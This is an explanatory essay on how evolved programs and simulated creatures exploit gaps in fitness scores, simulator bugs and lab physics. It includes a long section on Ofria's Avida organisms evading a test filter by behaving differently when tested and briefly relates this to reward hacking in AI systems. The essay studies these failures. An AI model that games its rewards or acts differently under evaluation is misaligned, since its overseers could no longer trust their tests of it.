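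Press and Dyson had identified a strategy that wins its matches. Within about a year, others determined whether it would persist by checking how it scores against copies of itself, which requires no simulation.

These analyses mostly assume that mutation can readily supply a strategy, which avoids the question of whether it will arise at all. *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature* tested that assumption in 2016 with simulated robots whose neural networks had to evolve any response to a partner's behaviour. When the experimenters introduced an average of one ready-made reciprocator per generation, reciprocity persisted in all 15 runs and led to a fairly high level of helping. Without these introductions, reciprocity appeared in none of ten populations, and nearly all the robots were plain defectors. Reciprocity could spread if it was a single mutation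 away from defection, as game-theoretic models usually assume, but in the robots it needed many mutations, and a robot with only some of them had no advantage over defectors.

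## Meeting the score without doing the task

Engineers who write fitness functions often face the same difficulty that kept reciprocity from evolving in the simulated robots. The behaviour they want may need many parts that work together, while another behaviour scores just as well with few. Lehman and colleagues observe that it is often simpler for evolution to exploit a loophole than to achieve the intended result. The loophole can be in the score itself, or in a quirk of the simulator or hardware that the score rewards. When a trained AI system exploits such a loophole, researchers call it reward hacking.

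### Gaps between the score and the aim

In 1994 Karl Sims published a system that evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks. Each genome described both a body and the network that drove its joints, and the highest-scoring fifth of the creatures survived each generation. Sims hoped they would move on land using limbs or snakelike motion, and he scored each one by its average speed along the ground over ten simulated seconds. According to Lehman and colleagues, his first attempts produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults to travel further.

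Tall creatures could score well by falling over. When a rigid pole ten metres tall topples, its midpoint moves about five metres sideways. Over ten seconds, that is an average of half a metre per second with no working joints, and a pole twice as tall scores twice as much. A mutation that lengthens a block therefore raises the score immediately, whereas a leg raises it only if its joints also move in a suitable rhythm. Sims fixed the test by letting each creature collapse before the measurement began. He switched off friction and the joint forces until the creature's centre of mass had settled at a stable minimum height, so that it could not gain speed by falling.

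Peter Krčah later bred similar creatures to jump as high as possible, and at first scored each one by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were what he wanted, creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm. But occasionally a tall tower evolved that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was already high. Krčah then changed the score to the greatest height reached by whichever block had been lowest at the start, so a motionless tower scored nothing.

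Some of the new creatures were extremely tall and scored nearly ten times better. Krčah learned why only when he watched them. Each had a few large blocks on top of a long thin pole. It kicked the foot of the pole off the ground, fell head first, and swung the foot up into the air. The score was based on the block that had started lowest, which was the foot, so the fall counted as a huge jump. A 70 cm pole would be enough to raise the score tenfold over a 7 cm jump. Sims had scored jumping by the height of a creature's lowest part. If that means the lowest part at each moment, the trick would have earned almost nothing, because the head is near the ground when the foot is high. Lehman and colleagues do not report how Krčah closed the second loophole.

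Software tests can leave similar gaps. GenProg evolves repairs for faulty programs, and its score is the number of tests that a candidate passes. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, value it mainly as proof that a computer can generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs. But people write tests with human programmers in mind, and Lehman and colleagues describe three cases in which GenProg's candidates passed without working:

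- Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory wanted to fix a program that sometimes failed to sort a list of numbers. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which contains no numbers out of order.
- In another experiment, the score compared a program's output with the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores, although they were still broken. One candidate had deleted the files, and the scoring code gave full marks whenever the files were missing.
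- To stop programs from running indefinitely, a third team limited the processor time that a candidate could use. Programs evolved that slept for ever, since a sleeping program uses no processor time.

Changing the score or forbidding certain actions eventually led to properly repaired programs in all three cases. Unlike the other two exploits, deleting the files gave the program that did it no advantage over later candidates, because they all received full marks too once the files were gone. This exploit was a single accident that disabled the score rather than a strategy refined by selection.

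Patterns in the test material can also let a system score well without doing the task. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune wanted to study how neural networks learn new things without forgetting old ones. They showed each network a series of objects, some edible and some poisonous, and rewarded or punished it for eating them. In every generation they changed which objects were poisonous, so that a network could not inherit the answer and would have to learn it. They were surprised when high-scoring networks evolved that had almost no connections and ignored most of the information about the objects. Food and poison had always alternated, so a network could score perfectly by eating every other item, using only its most recent reward as a cue. The researchers fixed this by randomising the order.

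### Repairs that left another exploit open

A score rarely includes everything an expert knows about what makes an answer sensible. Gagné and colleagues evolved a lens system that met every written specification and outperformed two supposedly near-optimal designs by a factor of two, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. Marc Schoenauer's team used evolution to infer the layers of rock underground from the echoes of controlled explosions. They scored each layout by a standard criterion in geology, based on how the waves align. The winning layouts scored very highly, but they were chaotic piles of many-sided rocks, which an expert dismissed at a glance.

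William Punch worked with physicists who hoped to find a new low-energy arrangement of carbon atoms, something like the hollow cage known as a buckyball. The search scored each arrangement using the physicists' own model of the forces between carbon atoms, which they had tested thoroughly. It put all the atoms at the same point in space, where the model gave a very low energy. The physicists patched the model to rule this out, but the next search found very low energies by violating another physical law. Lehman and colleagues report that the physicists then ended the collaboration.

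A model can pass careful checks and still fail in this way. Suppose it assigns far too low an energy to one arrangement in a million. A physicist who checks a hundred arrangements at random has about one chance in ten thousand of finding such an error. A search that tries ten million at random will find about ten, and will keep them because it keeps the arrangements with the lowest predicted energies. If a patch removes the worst error, the next worst ranks first. The patch improves the model but provides little evidence of how many errors remain.

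Some repairs last because they remove what several exploits have in common. Sims let his creatures collapse before the test began, which removed the energy that both falling and somersaulting depended on. Krčah's second rule dealt with towers that stood still, but a creature that moved could still benefit from being tall. Ofria also had to repair an experiment more than once, because organisms in Avida behaved differently when they were being tested.

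### Faults in simulators and programs

Sims also evolved creatures to swim, scoring them on speed, and some reached impossible speeds by rapidly twitching small parts of their bodies. This worked because his simulator calculated motion with Euler's method, which divides time into short steps and treats speed and force as constant within each step.

A weight on a spring shows how this method creates energy. Let *x* be the weight's position, *v* its velocity and ω a number that is larger the faster it oscillates. In a step of length Δ*t*, Euler's method changes *x* to *x* + *v*Δ*t*, and *v* to *v* − ω²*x*Δ*t*. The energy is proportional to *v*² + ω²*x*². Putting the new values into this expression and cancelling gives

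new energy = (1 + ω²Δ*t*²) × old energy

A real spring would neither gain nor lose energy. If ωΔ*t* is 0.01, the simulated spring gains about 1% in a hundred steps, which is easy to miss. If it oscillates ten times as fast, its energy grows to 2.7 times the original in the same number of steps. An error that hardly matters in ordinary swimming can therefore propel a creature that twitches rapidly. The simulator Sims described in 1994 used a more accurate method, which estimates its own error and adjusts the step length.

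The creatures that Sims bred for jumping exploited another fault. When corners of two body parts touched in a certain way, the collision code threw the creature into the air. By 1994 Sims had concluded that evolving creatures would inevitably exploit any bug that leaked energy, and even rounding errors. He called this a lazy and often amusing way to debug a simulator.

Anyone who repeated Sims's work could therefore have predicted this kind of exploit, but not which fault a new simulator contained. *Recent Developments in the Evolution of Morphologies*, which describes a re-implementation of his work on ordinary PCs, warns of deficiencies in off-the-shelf physics software. Cheney and colleagues found a new fault in 2013 when they evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save computing time, their simulator used longer time steps for bodies with fewer cells, and robots with only a few cells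 evolved. During the long steps, the robots' lowest cells sank into the ground before the simulator registered the contact and pushed them out with a strong upward force. This gave the robots free energy, which made them vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. The team increased the damping on contact with the ground, raised the minimum body size and changed how the simulator calculated its time step.

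In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to control the brakes that bring aircraft to a stop as they land on a carrier. An aircraft hooks on to a cable, and the software varies the pressure on two drums attached to the cable. The score rewarded low stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt expected the problem to be difficult and take many generations, but nearly perfect programs appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm and began to suspect the simulator. It stored the force in a limited amount of memory, and numbers too large to fit rolled over to zero, as a four-digit counter goes from 9999 to 0000. The winning programs created forces so large that the simulator sometimes recorded zero force and therefore no stress. Lehman and colleagues report that the experience led Feldt to early ideas about using evolution to find bugs in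 software.

An evolved program can also exploit a fault in somebody else's program. In the same year, students in Risto Miikkulainen's class at the University of Texas at Austin wrote programs to play five-in-a-row noughts and crosses on an unlimited board. Most entries were conventional programs that searched through possible moves, but one was an evolved neural network. It gave its move as coordinates, using units whose output grows exponentially, so that an input of 20 gives about 485 million (e²⁰). Networks evolved that immediately played a move extremely far away. Their opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the new square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. A board a million squares wide and a million high has a trillion squares. The score measured wins, and the networks won without playing well. Whether an organiser should count this as cheating or as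 a fair test of the opponents depends on what the contest was for. The collection mentions no repair.

An evolutionary search can expose a bug that has gone unnoticed through years of use. A team at the University of Freiburg evolved players for the Atari version of the 1980s arcade game Q*bert. One player completed the first level with a particular sequence of moves, after which the game kept awarding points instead of advancing. The player scored nearly a million points, while the previous best in such research was around 24,000. The game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

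### Circuits that depended on the laboratory

A simulator contains only the interactions that somebody programmed, including the mistakes, while a physical circuit also responds to temperature, stray electrical effects and other conditions around it. *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes Thompson's attempt to use these physical effects. His chip was a field-programmable gate array, a grid of simple logic cells whose functions and connections software can rewrite. He evolved the 1,800 bits that configured a ten-by-ten corner of the grid and tested every candidate on the chip itself.

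The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone, with no clock and no components outside the chip. A signal passes through one cell in a few billionths of a second, about a hundred thousand times faster than the tones repeat, and many people thought the task impossible. The score was the difference between the circuit's average output voltage for the two tones. The measuring equipment responded slightly differently to the two frequencies, so a circuit that copied its input to its output would have received a small score, and the population would have become stuck there. Thompson therefore scaled the two readings so that copying scored zero.

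By about generation 4,100, the best circuit worked perfectly. Thompson then looked for cells that he could hold at a constant value without affecting the output, and found that only 32 cells mattered. Some of these had no connection through which they could influence the output, yet holding one of them constant severely damaged the circuit's performance. He suggested that they acted through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. Later measurements showed that the circuit is inactive while the input is high, but within 200 billionths of a second of the input's fall, its output correctly reflects how long the high period lasted. The unconnected cells turned out to fine-tune delays in nearby signals, but the source of the timing remained unexplained.

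The circuit did the task it had evolved to do, and Lehman and colleagues class it among the results that exceeded expectations. It is an exploit only if the aim includes working under other conditions, as an engineer's usually does. The circuit worked over the 10 °C range the population had been exposed to, but its output began to flicker outside that range. Its score fell by about 7% in another part of the same chip. A different member of the final population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and another hundred generations restored perfect performance. Thompson had deliberately left evolution free to use the physics of the silicon, so he could expect some dependence on the chip and its temperature. He planned to fix this by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures.

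Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, report that Adrian Thompson later created a conditioning environment called the "Evolvatron". They also measured how much chips differ by running the same hand-designed oscillator on four chips of one model. Its frequency ranged from 9.365 to 9.912 MHz, a difference of nearly 6%, so a circuit that relies on the exact delays in one chip can easily fail on another.

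Whitley and colleagues evolved an oscillator and scored each circuit by how closely its number of pulses in one second matched a target, without measuring how regular the pulses were. A pulse was any rise in the output past 2 volts. The best circuit got a perfect score by holding a high voltage that dipped at irregular intervals, because each recovery counted as a pulse. When they sampled its output over time, the frequency strayed from the target by as much as 100 Hz.

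Another oscillator experiment combined a gap in the score with a peculiarity of the laboratory. Bird and Layzell, in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*, describe how Layzell connected ten transistors through programmable switches and tried to evolve a steady 25 kHz signal without capacitors, the usual source of timing. Oscillation was so unlikely to arise by chance that rewarding only oscillation got him nowhere. He therefore rewarded any output, including noise, to give selection something to work on. For frequencies above 60 Hz, the score was

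*a* + *k* (*f*<sub>min</sub> / *f*<sub>max</sub>) (*f*<sub>target</sub> − |*f*<sub>target</sub> − *f*|)

Here *a* is the average amplitude of the output, *f* is its average frequency, and *k* is a constant. The ratio of the lowest to the highest measured frequency, *f*<sub>min</sub>/*f*<sub>max</sub>, rewards a steady frequency, and the last bracket rewards closeness to the target. At 60 Hz or below, the score depended only on the amplitude.

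Ten of the twenty runs produced real oscillators within 1% of the target. Some other circuits also scored well, but their output was weak and its frequency fluctuated rapidly. They were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers, with tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial. The signals were steady enough during the two-millisecond test to earn a high score. Layzell had foreseen a similar problem. He set the limit at 60 Hz to make sure that the equipment was not detecting the 50 Hz hum of British mains electricity, but this did not exclude the radio signals.

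Other circuits from the same laboratory depended on its equipment. Some worked only while an oscilloscope was connected, because current flowed through the oscilloscope. Others stopped oscillating when somebody unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench. The radio was a failure for anyone who wanted an oscillator, but Bird and Layzell do not propose a repair. They argue that constraining the search would make circuits easier to understand but would also prevent discoveries like this one, which they regard as a rare case of a device constructing a new kind of sensor.

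### What the collected stories can establish

Most of these cases are among the 32 anecdotes that Lehman and colleagues published from 90 submissions. They grouped the anecdotes into misspecified fitness functions, unintended debugging, results that exceeded expectations, and convergence with biology. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so the people who ran the experiments vouched for the accounts. Some of the stories also have independent support. In *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, Sims points to video outtakes of the unexpected ways his creatures cheated, and the papers on the evolved chip are far more detailed than the anecdote.

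The collection is strong evidence that exploits are varied and that they recur. It represents the work of more than 50 researchers and includes exploits in simulated animals, software repair, optics, geophysics and games. Similar faults also appear in unrelated programs. For example, Cheney's robots drew free energy from one simulator about twenty years after Sims's creatures did so in another.

The collection cannot show how often exploits occur, because the total number of experiments is unknown. Ninety surprises would be a rate of 10% among 900 experiments, but 0.01% among 900,000. The call asked only for surprises, and the organisers published the best of them, which makes exploits look more common than they are. Lost and unnoticed cases make them look less common. Some researchers have retired or forgotten their stories, and nobody can report an exploit that they mistook for a success,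 as Krčah might have done had he looked only at the scores. Lehman and colleagues judge from experience, without a measurement, that surprise is common and that its most frequent form is probably a mismatch between the intended and the actual selection. They suggest surveying practitioners next, but note that a survey would still rely on people's own reports of surprise.

Rates can be calculated where someone has examined a complete set of results, such as Layzell's twenty runs. In a larger example, other researchers re-examined 55 defects that GenProg had reportedly repaired. For 37 of them, none of the patches produced correct outputs even on the inputs used in the tests. These patches had passed because the software that checked them had errors. The 37 of 55 figure applies to one tool and one set of defects.

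Lehman and colleagues blame hindsight bias for the impression that competent experimenters should have predicted these outcomes. They add that such solutions often seem too ridiculous for experts to think of excluding them. Experimenters' actions before they knew the explanation are better evidence than their later memories of how they felt. Krčah wrote a new rule specifically to defeat tall towers, and is unlikely to have chosen one he knew a taller creature could beat. Feldt searched his algorithm for bugs before he suspected the simulator.

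This evidence concerns the mechanism of each exploit, so a sceptic could still say that the kind of exploit was foreseeable. Sims said as much about simulators in 1994, and Lehman and colleagues agree that experienced researchers develop better intuitions, though even they still get comical results from new simulations. But expecting exploits can also mislead experts. When Babak Hodjat tested a computing platform on a standard problem of routing signals, it evolved solutions that seemed to have too few rules to be correct. His team assumed that the solutions were exploiting a bug in the scoring, and ran one on every possible input to expose the bug. The solution got every answer right, and it needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the platform evaluated them.

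## Organisms that behaved differently when tested

Hodjat's team could check its suspiciously short solution on every possible input. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, tested his organisms on a single set of inputs, and the results misled him. Organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves on those inputs but copied faster than their ancestors on others. Ofria changed the test, but the organisms kept getting faster until he tried a third method.

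### Speed and robustness

Ofria was studying how organisms cope with a high mutation rate. Fast copying helps, but so does robustness, the ability of a genome to keep working after a mutation. Suppose one organism makes ten copies in the time another makes eight, and a mutation disables a copy of the fast organism 60% of the time but a copy of the slow one only 20%. If one copy in ten carries a mutation, the fast organism leaves 9.4 working copies on average and the slow one 7.84. If every copy carries one, the slow organism leaves more working copies, an average of 6.4 compared with 4.

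In 2001 Ofria, Christoph Adami and three other researchers demonstrated this reversal in Avida. From each of 40 ancestors they bred two populations, one with four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the pairs, the dominant organism from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two competed, the slower one won in all 12 cases once the mutation rate was high enough. They called the effect "survival of the flattest". The name refers to a landscape where height stands for copying rate, according to an announcement from Caltech, where several of the researchers worked. The fast organisms occupy a narrow peak, where most mutations lead steeply downhill, while the robust ones live on lower but flatter ground.

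Wilke and Adami (2003) write that a population can raise its average fitness by becoming more robust to mutations, even while its members copy more slowly. An experimenter who sees only the rise in average fitness therefore cannot tell whether robustness or copying speed has improved.

Avida's rewards make the two especially hard to separate. *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (Covert, 2010) lists the standard bonuses, which multiply an organism's claim on processor time by 2 for the easiest tasks and by 32 for the hardest. An organism that performs all nine tasks multiplies its claim by 2²⁵, or about 34 million. Gains in robustness could easily go unnoticed beside increases of that size, so Ofria tried to prevent the organisms from getting faster at all.

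### A test with fixed inputs

Lehman and colleagues describe the filter Ofria built. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and ran the mutant alone in a separate test environment to measure how fast it copied itself. The system deleted mutants that were faster than their parents and kept the rest. "You'd think that would turn off any further adaptation," Ofria said in Zimmer (2005), a magazine article about Avida. Copying rates stayed constant at first, then began to rise.

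Ofria eventually found that the test environment supplied the same input numbers every time. The organisms had evolved code that processed those numbers differently from others.

Neither account describes the code, but an organism would not have needed to store the test numbers. Suppose the first test number happens to be larger than the second. A program that stops whenever the first number is larger will stop in every test, but only about half the time in the population, where the inputs vary. That halves its reproduction, but descendants that acquire a task that makes them eight times faster still reproduce four times as fast as their ancestors did. If a later mutation narrows the condition so that they stop for only a quarter of ordinary inputs, they reproduce six times as fast. The filter deletes none of these mutants because all of them stop in the test.

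The first step on this route is harmful, but Ofria's filter removed only improvements. Covert later showed that initially harmful mutations can matter a great deal in Avida. The 50 populations in which he blocked such mutations ended up significantly less fit than 50 he left alone.

An organism could also avoid deletion by not reproducing in the test at all. Avida's documentation page *Settings for genealogy info in the test cpu* (2014) explains that an isolated test runs for a set number of steps, after which an organism that has not reproduced is labelled non-viable. With the suggested setting, a genome of 50 instructions gets 1,000 steps. A filter against fast copiers doesn't need to delete non-viable mutants, because they would normally die without offspring anyway. Once a lineage stops reproducing in every test, the filter can no longer detect any of its later improvements.

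Lehman and colleagues write that the organisms stopped copying themselves, but Zimmer writes that they stopped processing numbers. An organism that only stopped processing numbers would still have reproduced in the test, without the bonus, and would have looked like an ordinary organism that had not improved. Ofria could have caught organisms that stopped copying themselves by also deleting every mutant that did not reproduce in the test, but that rule would have missed organisms that only stopped processing numbers.

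### A test with random inputs

Ofria next gave the test environment random inputs with the same distribution as those in the population. This helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms now performed the rewarded tasks only some of the time. A mutant that happened not to perform its task during the test stayed in the population, where it performed the task often enough to copy itself faster.

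The randomness probably came from the inputs. Covert notes that the number of steps an organism needs to reproduce is almost always fixed, so Avida's organisms have little randomness of their own. But a program that performs a task only if the first number is larger than the second will perform it for about half of all random inputs. A condition like this could single out the fixed inputs, but its result becomes random when the inputs vary.

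A simplified calculation shows why an intermediate frequency is best. Let *p* be the probability that a mutant performs the task on any one occasion, and suppose it faces a single test. It passes if it does not perform the task there, which has probability 1 − *p*. If its later gain is proportional to *p*, its expected gain is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) = 1/4 − (*p* − 1/2)²

The product *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that a mutant performs the task, is largest when *p* is one half. It is 0.25 at that point, but only 0.09 when *p* is 0.1 or 0.9. A mutant that always performs the task never passes the test, and one that never performs it gains nothing.

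Lehman and colleagues also use one half, but as an example and not a measurement. The best frequency in the actual experiment could have been lower or higher:

- Later mutations trigger new tests. If a lineage has to pass *k* tests, the product becomes *p*(1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, which is largest at *p* = 1/(*k* + 1). With nine tests, the best frequency is one in ten.
- Faster copying compounds, which favours a higher frequency. Suppose the task doubles an organism's speed, so that a lineage grows by a factor of 1 + *p* per round relative to its rivals. After one test and ten rounds, a lineage with *p* = 1/2 can expect to have grown by a factor of 0.5 × 1.5¹⁰, or about 29. With *p* = 3/4, the factor is 0.25 × 1.75¹⁰, or about 67.

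The best *p* in the formula is above zero for any number of tests, so more tests of the same kind would have reduced, but not eliminated, the benefit of performing the task occasionally.

Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each lineage. The system eliminated, in real time, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. Presumably, Ofria now measured copying in the population itself, where an organism can lower its measured rate only by copying more slowly. Comparing an organism with its whole line of ancestors also catches gains too small to notice in a single generation, such as a 1% increase in speed, which would make a lineage 2.7 times as fast if repeated for 100 generations.

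### Why no organism had to understand the test

Ofria told Zimmer that the organisms in the test environment in effect said "Let's play dead", and Lehman and colleagues liken the test to a predator. These descriptions suggest a purpose, but the process does not require one, and no organism needed a model of the test or the tester. Mutants differ in how fast they copy in the test and in the population, and their offspring inherit the difference. The filter acts only on speed in the test, so natural selection can still favor mutants that copy faster in the population.

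| | Faster than its parent in the test | Not faster in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Faster in the population | Deleted | Stays and spreads |
| Not faster in the population | Deleted | Stays but has no advantage |

Suppose a thousand faster mutants arise, and 999 of them are faster in both the test and the population. The filter deletes those 999 and leaves the one that is faster only in the population. That mutant is now the fastest organism there, whereas without the filter it would have had to compete with the other 999. The filter itself therefore makes it advantageous to behave differently in the test.

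How much a mutant gains by evading a filter depends on what the filter removes. Covert's filter removed harmful mutations, which selection usually eliminates anyway, so a mutant that evaded it would usually have gained little. But Ofria's filter removed the mutants that selection favoured most. The Z80 programs that halted early during validation faced no such filter.

Anyone who had drawn up this table before the experiment could have predicted the kind of strategy that evolved, but predicting the mechanism would have required noticing that the test inputs never changed. After the first round, Ofria knew both the strategy and the mechanism, and his fix addressed the mechanism. But the test was still separate from life in the population, so an organism could still perform a task in one and not in the other. Organisms that performed tasks at random exploited this separation in a new way.

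### One experimenter's account

Everything in the two accounts comes from Ofria, a co-author of the 2020 collection, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Zimmer's version shows that Ofria was telling the story of the first round by 2005, when by his account the experiment was recent. The second and third rounds appear only in the later version. In 2005 Ofria still said of his organisms, "I can't get them to stop adapting," so he may not yet have found the method that worked. Neither account includes the number of runs, the time the strategies took to evolve, the code of any organism, or what Ofria eventually learned about robustness.

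A fuller publication would settle much of this, but none seems to exist. Judging by its title, the most likely candidate is *Clever creatures*, a set of case studies of evolved digital organisms by Grabowski, Bryson and colleagues (2011), including Ofria. But Lehman and colleagues cite Grabowski's work for a different surprise. Organisms had to follow a trail of nutrients but could not sense where it ended, so the researchers expected even the best to take one step too many. One organism got a perfect score by counting its steps. The same five researchers analysed step-counting in detail in *A Case Study of the De Novo Evolution* (2013). Covert, who worked at Ofria's university, wrote in 2010 that nobody had previously done extensive research that disabled whole classes of mutations, which also suggests that Ofria's experiment had not led to a full study.

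The account is good evidence that this kind of filter can fail in this way, because the mechanism is simple and follows from how Avida works. It provides no evidence of how often such filters fail.

A controlled repetition of Ofria's work could follow the design of Covert's experiments. Covert used populations of up to 10,000 organisms, each with 50 instructions, and ran 50 populations per treatment for about 45,000 generations. The repetition would need one set of populations for each of Ofria's three methods and another with no filter. It would also need a set in which the system deletes the same number of mutants at random, because deleting mutants for any reason reduces the supply of new variation.

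The most important measurement would be each organism's copying rate, both in the test and in the population, throughout the run. Rising rates in the population alone would not prove that organisms recognised the inputs. Covert found that some mutants copy themselves inaccurately, which introduces further changes and makes it hard to classify a mutation by its effect. He sterilised these mutants, and a repetition would have to do the same or count them separately.

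To test directly whether an organism recognises the fixed inputs, the researchers could run it in isolation with those inputs and then with fresh ones. If it stops only for the fixed inputs, they could undo the mutations in its ancestry one at a time to find which made its behaviour conditional, and whether that happened before or after it became faster. To measure *p* for the second round, they could run each organism on a thousand random inputs and count how often it performs each task.

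Researchers should also report how many populations evolved each strategy. If a strategy evolves in one run in twenty, even 50 runs have about an 8% chance of missing it.

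## Why the rules do not reveal the strategies

The programmer of a digital world can read all its rules, whereas a field biologist has to infer most of what governs an animal's behaviour. Yet programmers can still fail to work out the strategies before running the system. Charles Ofria wrote the filter that his organisms evaded, and Thomas Ray designed every instruction that his parasites executed. Explanations for such failures range from theorems about what no computer can do to checks that nobody thought of making.

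### What undecidability rules out

The best-known limit on predicting programs is the halting problem, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936. No program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Suppose a checker could do this. Someone could then write a second program that takes a program's text and uses the checker to find out whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If the checker answers yes, the second program runs forever, and if it answers no, the second program stops. When the second program is given its own text, it does the opposite of whatever the checker answers, so the checker is wrong.

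In 1953 Henry Rice generalised the result that no algorithm can solve the halting problem. Rice's theorem states that, for any property of a program's results that some programs have and others lack, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. For example, suppose a checker could tell whether any given program ever prints the genome of Tierra's first parasite. To find out whether a silent program P stops, one could give the checker a new program that runs P and then prints that genome. The new program prints the genome only if P stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

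Lehman and colleagues draw on this area of theory when they argue that nobody can predict the outcome of many programs without running them. But in the halting problem, even running the program may not give an answer, because a program that has run for a billion steps may stop at the next one or never. In *What Is Ruliology?*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram distinguishes these two difficulties. Learning what a simple rule does in a particular case may take a lot of computation, but formal undecidability arises when someone asks what it will do over unlimited time.

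Digital evolution runs in a finite memory, where the halting problem does not strictly apply. Tierra's memory holds 60,000 instructions, or 300,000 bits, so it can have 2³⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ different contents, a number with about 90,000 digits. The processors, queues and random mutation generator also have a finite number of states. A deterministic machine that returns to an earlier state must repeat everything that followed. In principle, an observer could therefore learn everything the system would ever do by running it until it repeated itself, although in practice no one has enough time.

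In a much smaller system, a researcher can test every strategy. Wolfram (2026), in *Games between Programs*, studied strategies for repeated games, each a machine with two or three internal states. Two machines with two states each have only four joint states, so their play must eventually repeat in a cycle of at most four rounds. For machines with three states, the limit is nine. He identified 22 different strategies with two states and 956 with three, and played every strategy against every other of its size.

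We can sometimes establish what a particular program will do, even though no algorithm can do so for every program. The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Conway proved that patterns in this grid can carry out any computation. As Bedau (1997) points out in *Weak Emergence*, it follows that no algorithm can decide for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. But anyone can work out by hand that a square of four living cells never changes. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino changes unpredictably and throws off smaller patterns. Its fate was once an open question, but we now know that it settles after 1,103 steps.

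Undecidability also does not distinguish surprising programs from ordinary ones. The theorems apply equally to Tierra's programming language and to the one a word processor is written in, but word processors mostly do what their authors expect.

### Having to run the system

Bedau's own explanation concerns finite runs. He calls a large-scale feature of a system weakly emergent if one can derive it from the rules for the parts and the external conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. External conditions include the starting state and every accidental event during the run. The definition does not depend on anyone's intelligence, because even an ideal calculator would have to run the simulation, though it would finish faster than a human.

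Weakly emergent features are predictable in principle under this definition, because simulating a system counts as deriving its behavior. In practice, predicting an evolving system this way would require knowing every random mutation in advance. Bedau also concedes that he knows of no proof that finding the R pentomino's final state requires simulation. The evidence for this is that people have looked for a shortcut and not found one.

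Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if it has no shortcut, so that finding its state after a million steps takes about as much work as running a million steps. A glider, a five-cell pattern in the Game of Life, is reducible because it moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, it will be a million cells away after four million steps. Some programs are certainly irreducible. With a time limit added, the contrary program in Turing's argument defeats any checker meant to determine, in every case and in far fewer than a million steps, whether a program stops within a million steps. Wolfram conjectures that irreducibility is also common among very simple rules whose behaviour looks complex.

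Since 2024 Wolfram has applied the idea of computational irreducibility to evolution. In a model published in *Complex Systems* (2025), the genome is a rule for colouring cells, and the organism is the pattern that the rule produces. A random change to the rule survives if it does not lower the fitness, which might be how long the pattern lasts before dying out. *Foundations of Biological Evolution* concluded that irreducibility rather than selection seemed to be the "dominant force" in this model. *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, an essay Wolfram published in October 2026, calls irreducibility the "raw material" on which adaptive evolution acts. Simple rules readily produce intricate behaviour, and selection keeps the behaviour that happens to score well.

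This is a plausible account of why evolved designs are so often intricate and hard to read. It still leaves room to predict some things about them, as Wolfram accepts. The October essay argues that theory can show why varied forms must appear. *What's Special about Life?* adds that knowing only that a fitness function is computationally simple may be enough to deduce general properties of what evolves. Irreducibility is also a poor explanation of many individual surprises. *Towards a Theory of Bugs* proposes it as a way of thinking about software bugs in general, but the energy leak that Karl Sims's swimming creatures exploited follows from one line of algebra.

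The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld replied most directly to Wolfram. They asked whether an irreducible system can have a simple large-scale description, since a forecaster rarely needs the state of every part. They studied elementary cellular automata, which are rows of black and white cells. A cell's next colour depends on its present colour and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the next colour for each of the eight possible combinations, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

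Rule 146 illustrates the method. A cell becomes black if it and both neighbours are black, or if it is white and exactly one neighbour is black. The pattern looks random, but a case-by-case check shows that three adjacent cells are all black only if the five cells centred on them were all black one step earlier. Three steps earlier, nine cells must have been black. Suppose we divide the row into blocks of three and call a block black only if all its cells are. After every three steps, a block is black exactly when it and both neighbouring blocks were black before. This is rule 128, under which black regions can only shrink. A solid run of 301 black cells will therefore shrink to three after 149 steps, whatever the colours of the surrounding cells.

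In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld report that they found such a coarse description for 240 of the 256 rules. They do not know whether the other 16 lack one or their computers were too slow to find it. The result is weaker than it looks from the count, because nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. The only elementary rule with such a proof was rule 110, and its one fully predictable description contains almost no information. The sequence white, black, white, black, white can occur only in the starting row, so one can predict that it will not appear in any later row.

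In *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld looked for a better example in a 14-colour automaton that can imitate any other. They reduced it to a four-colour version in which nothing ever changes. The reduced version correctly tracks three kinds of persistent structure and ignores everything else. However, the automaton's inventors had left part of its rule table blank, and the reduction depends on how Israeli and Goldenfeld filled it in. These examples prove that behaviour can be irreducible in detail and still predictable at a larger scale, but they do not show that the predictable part will be the part anyone cares about.

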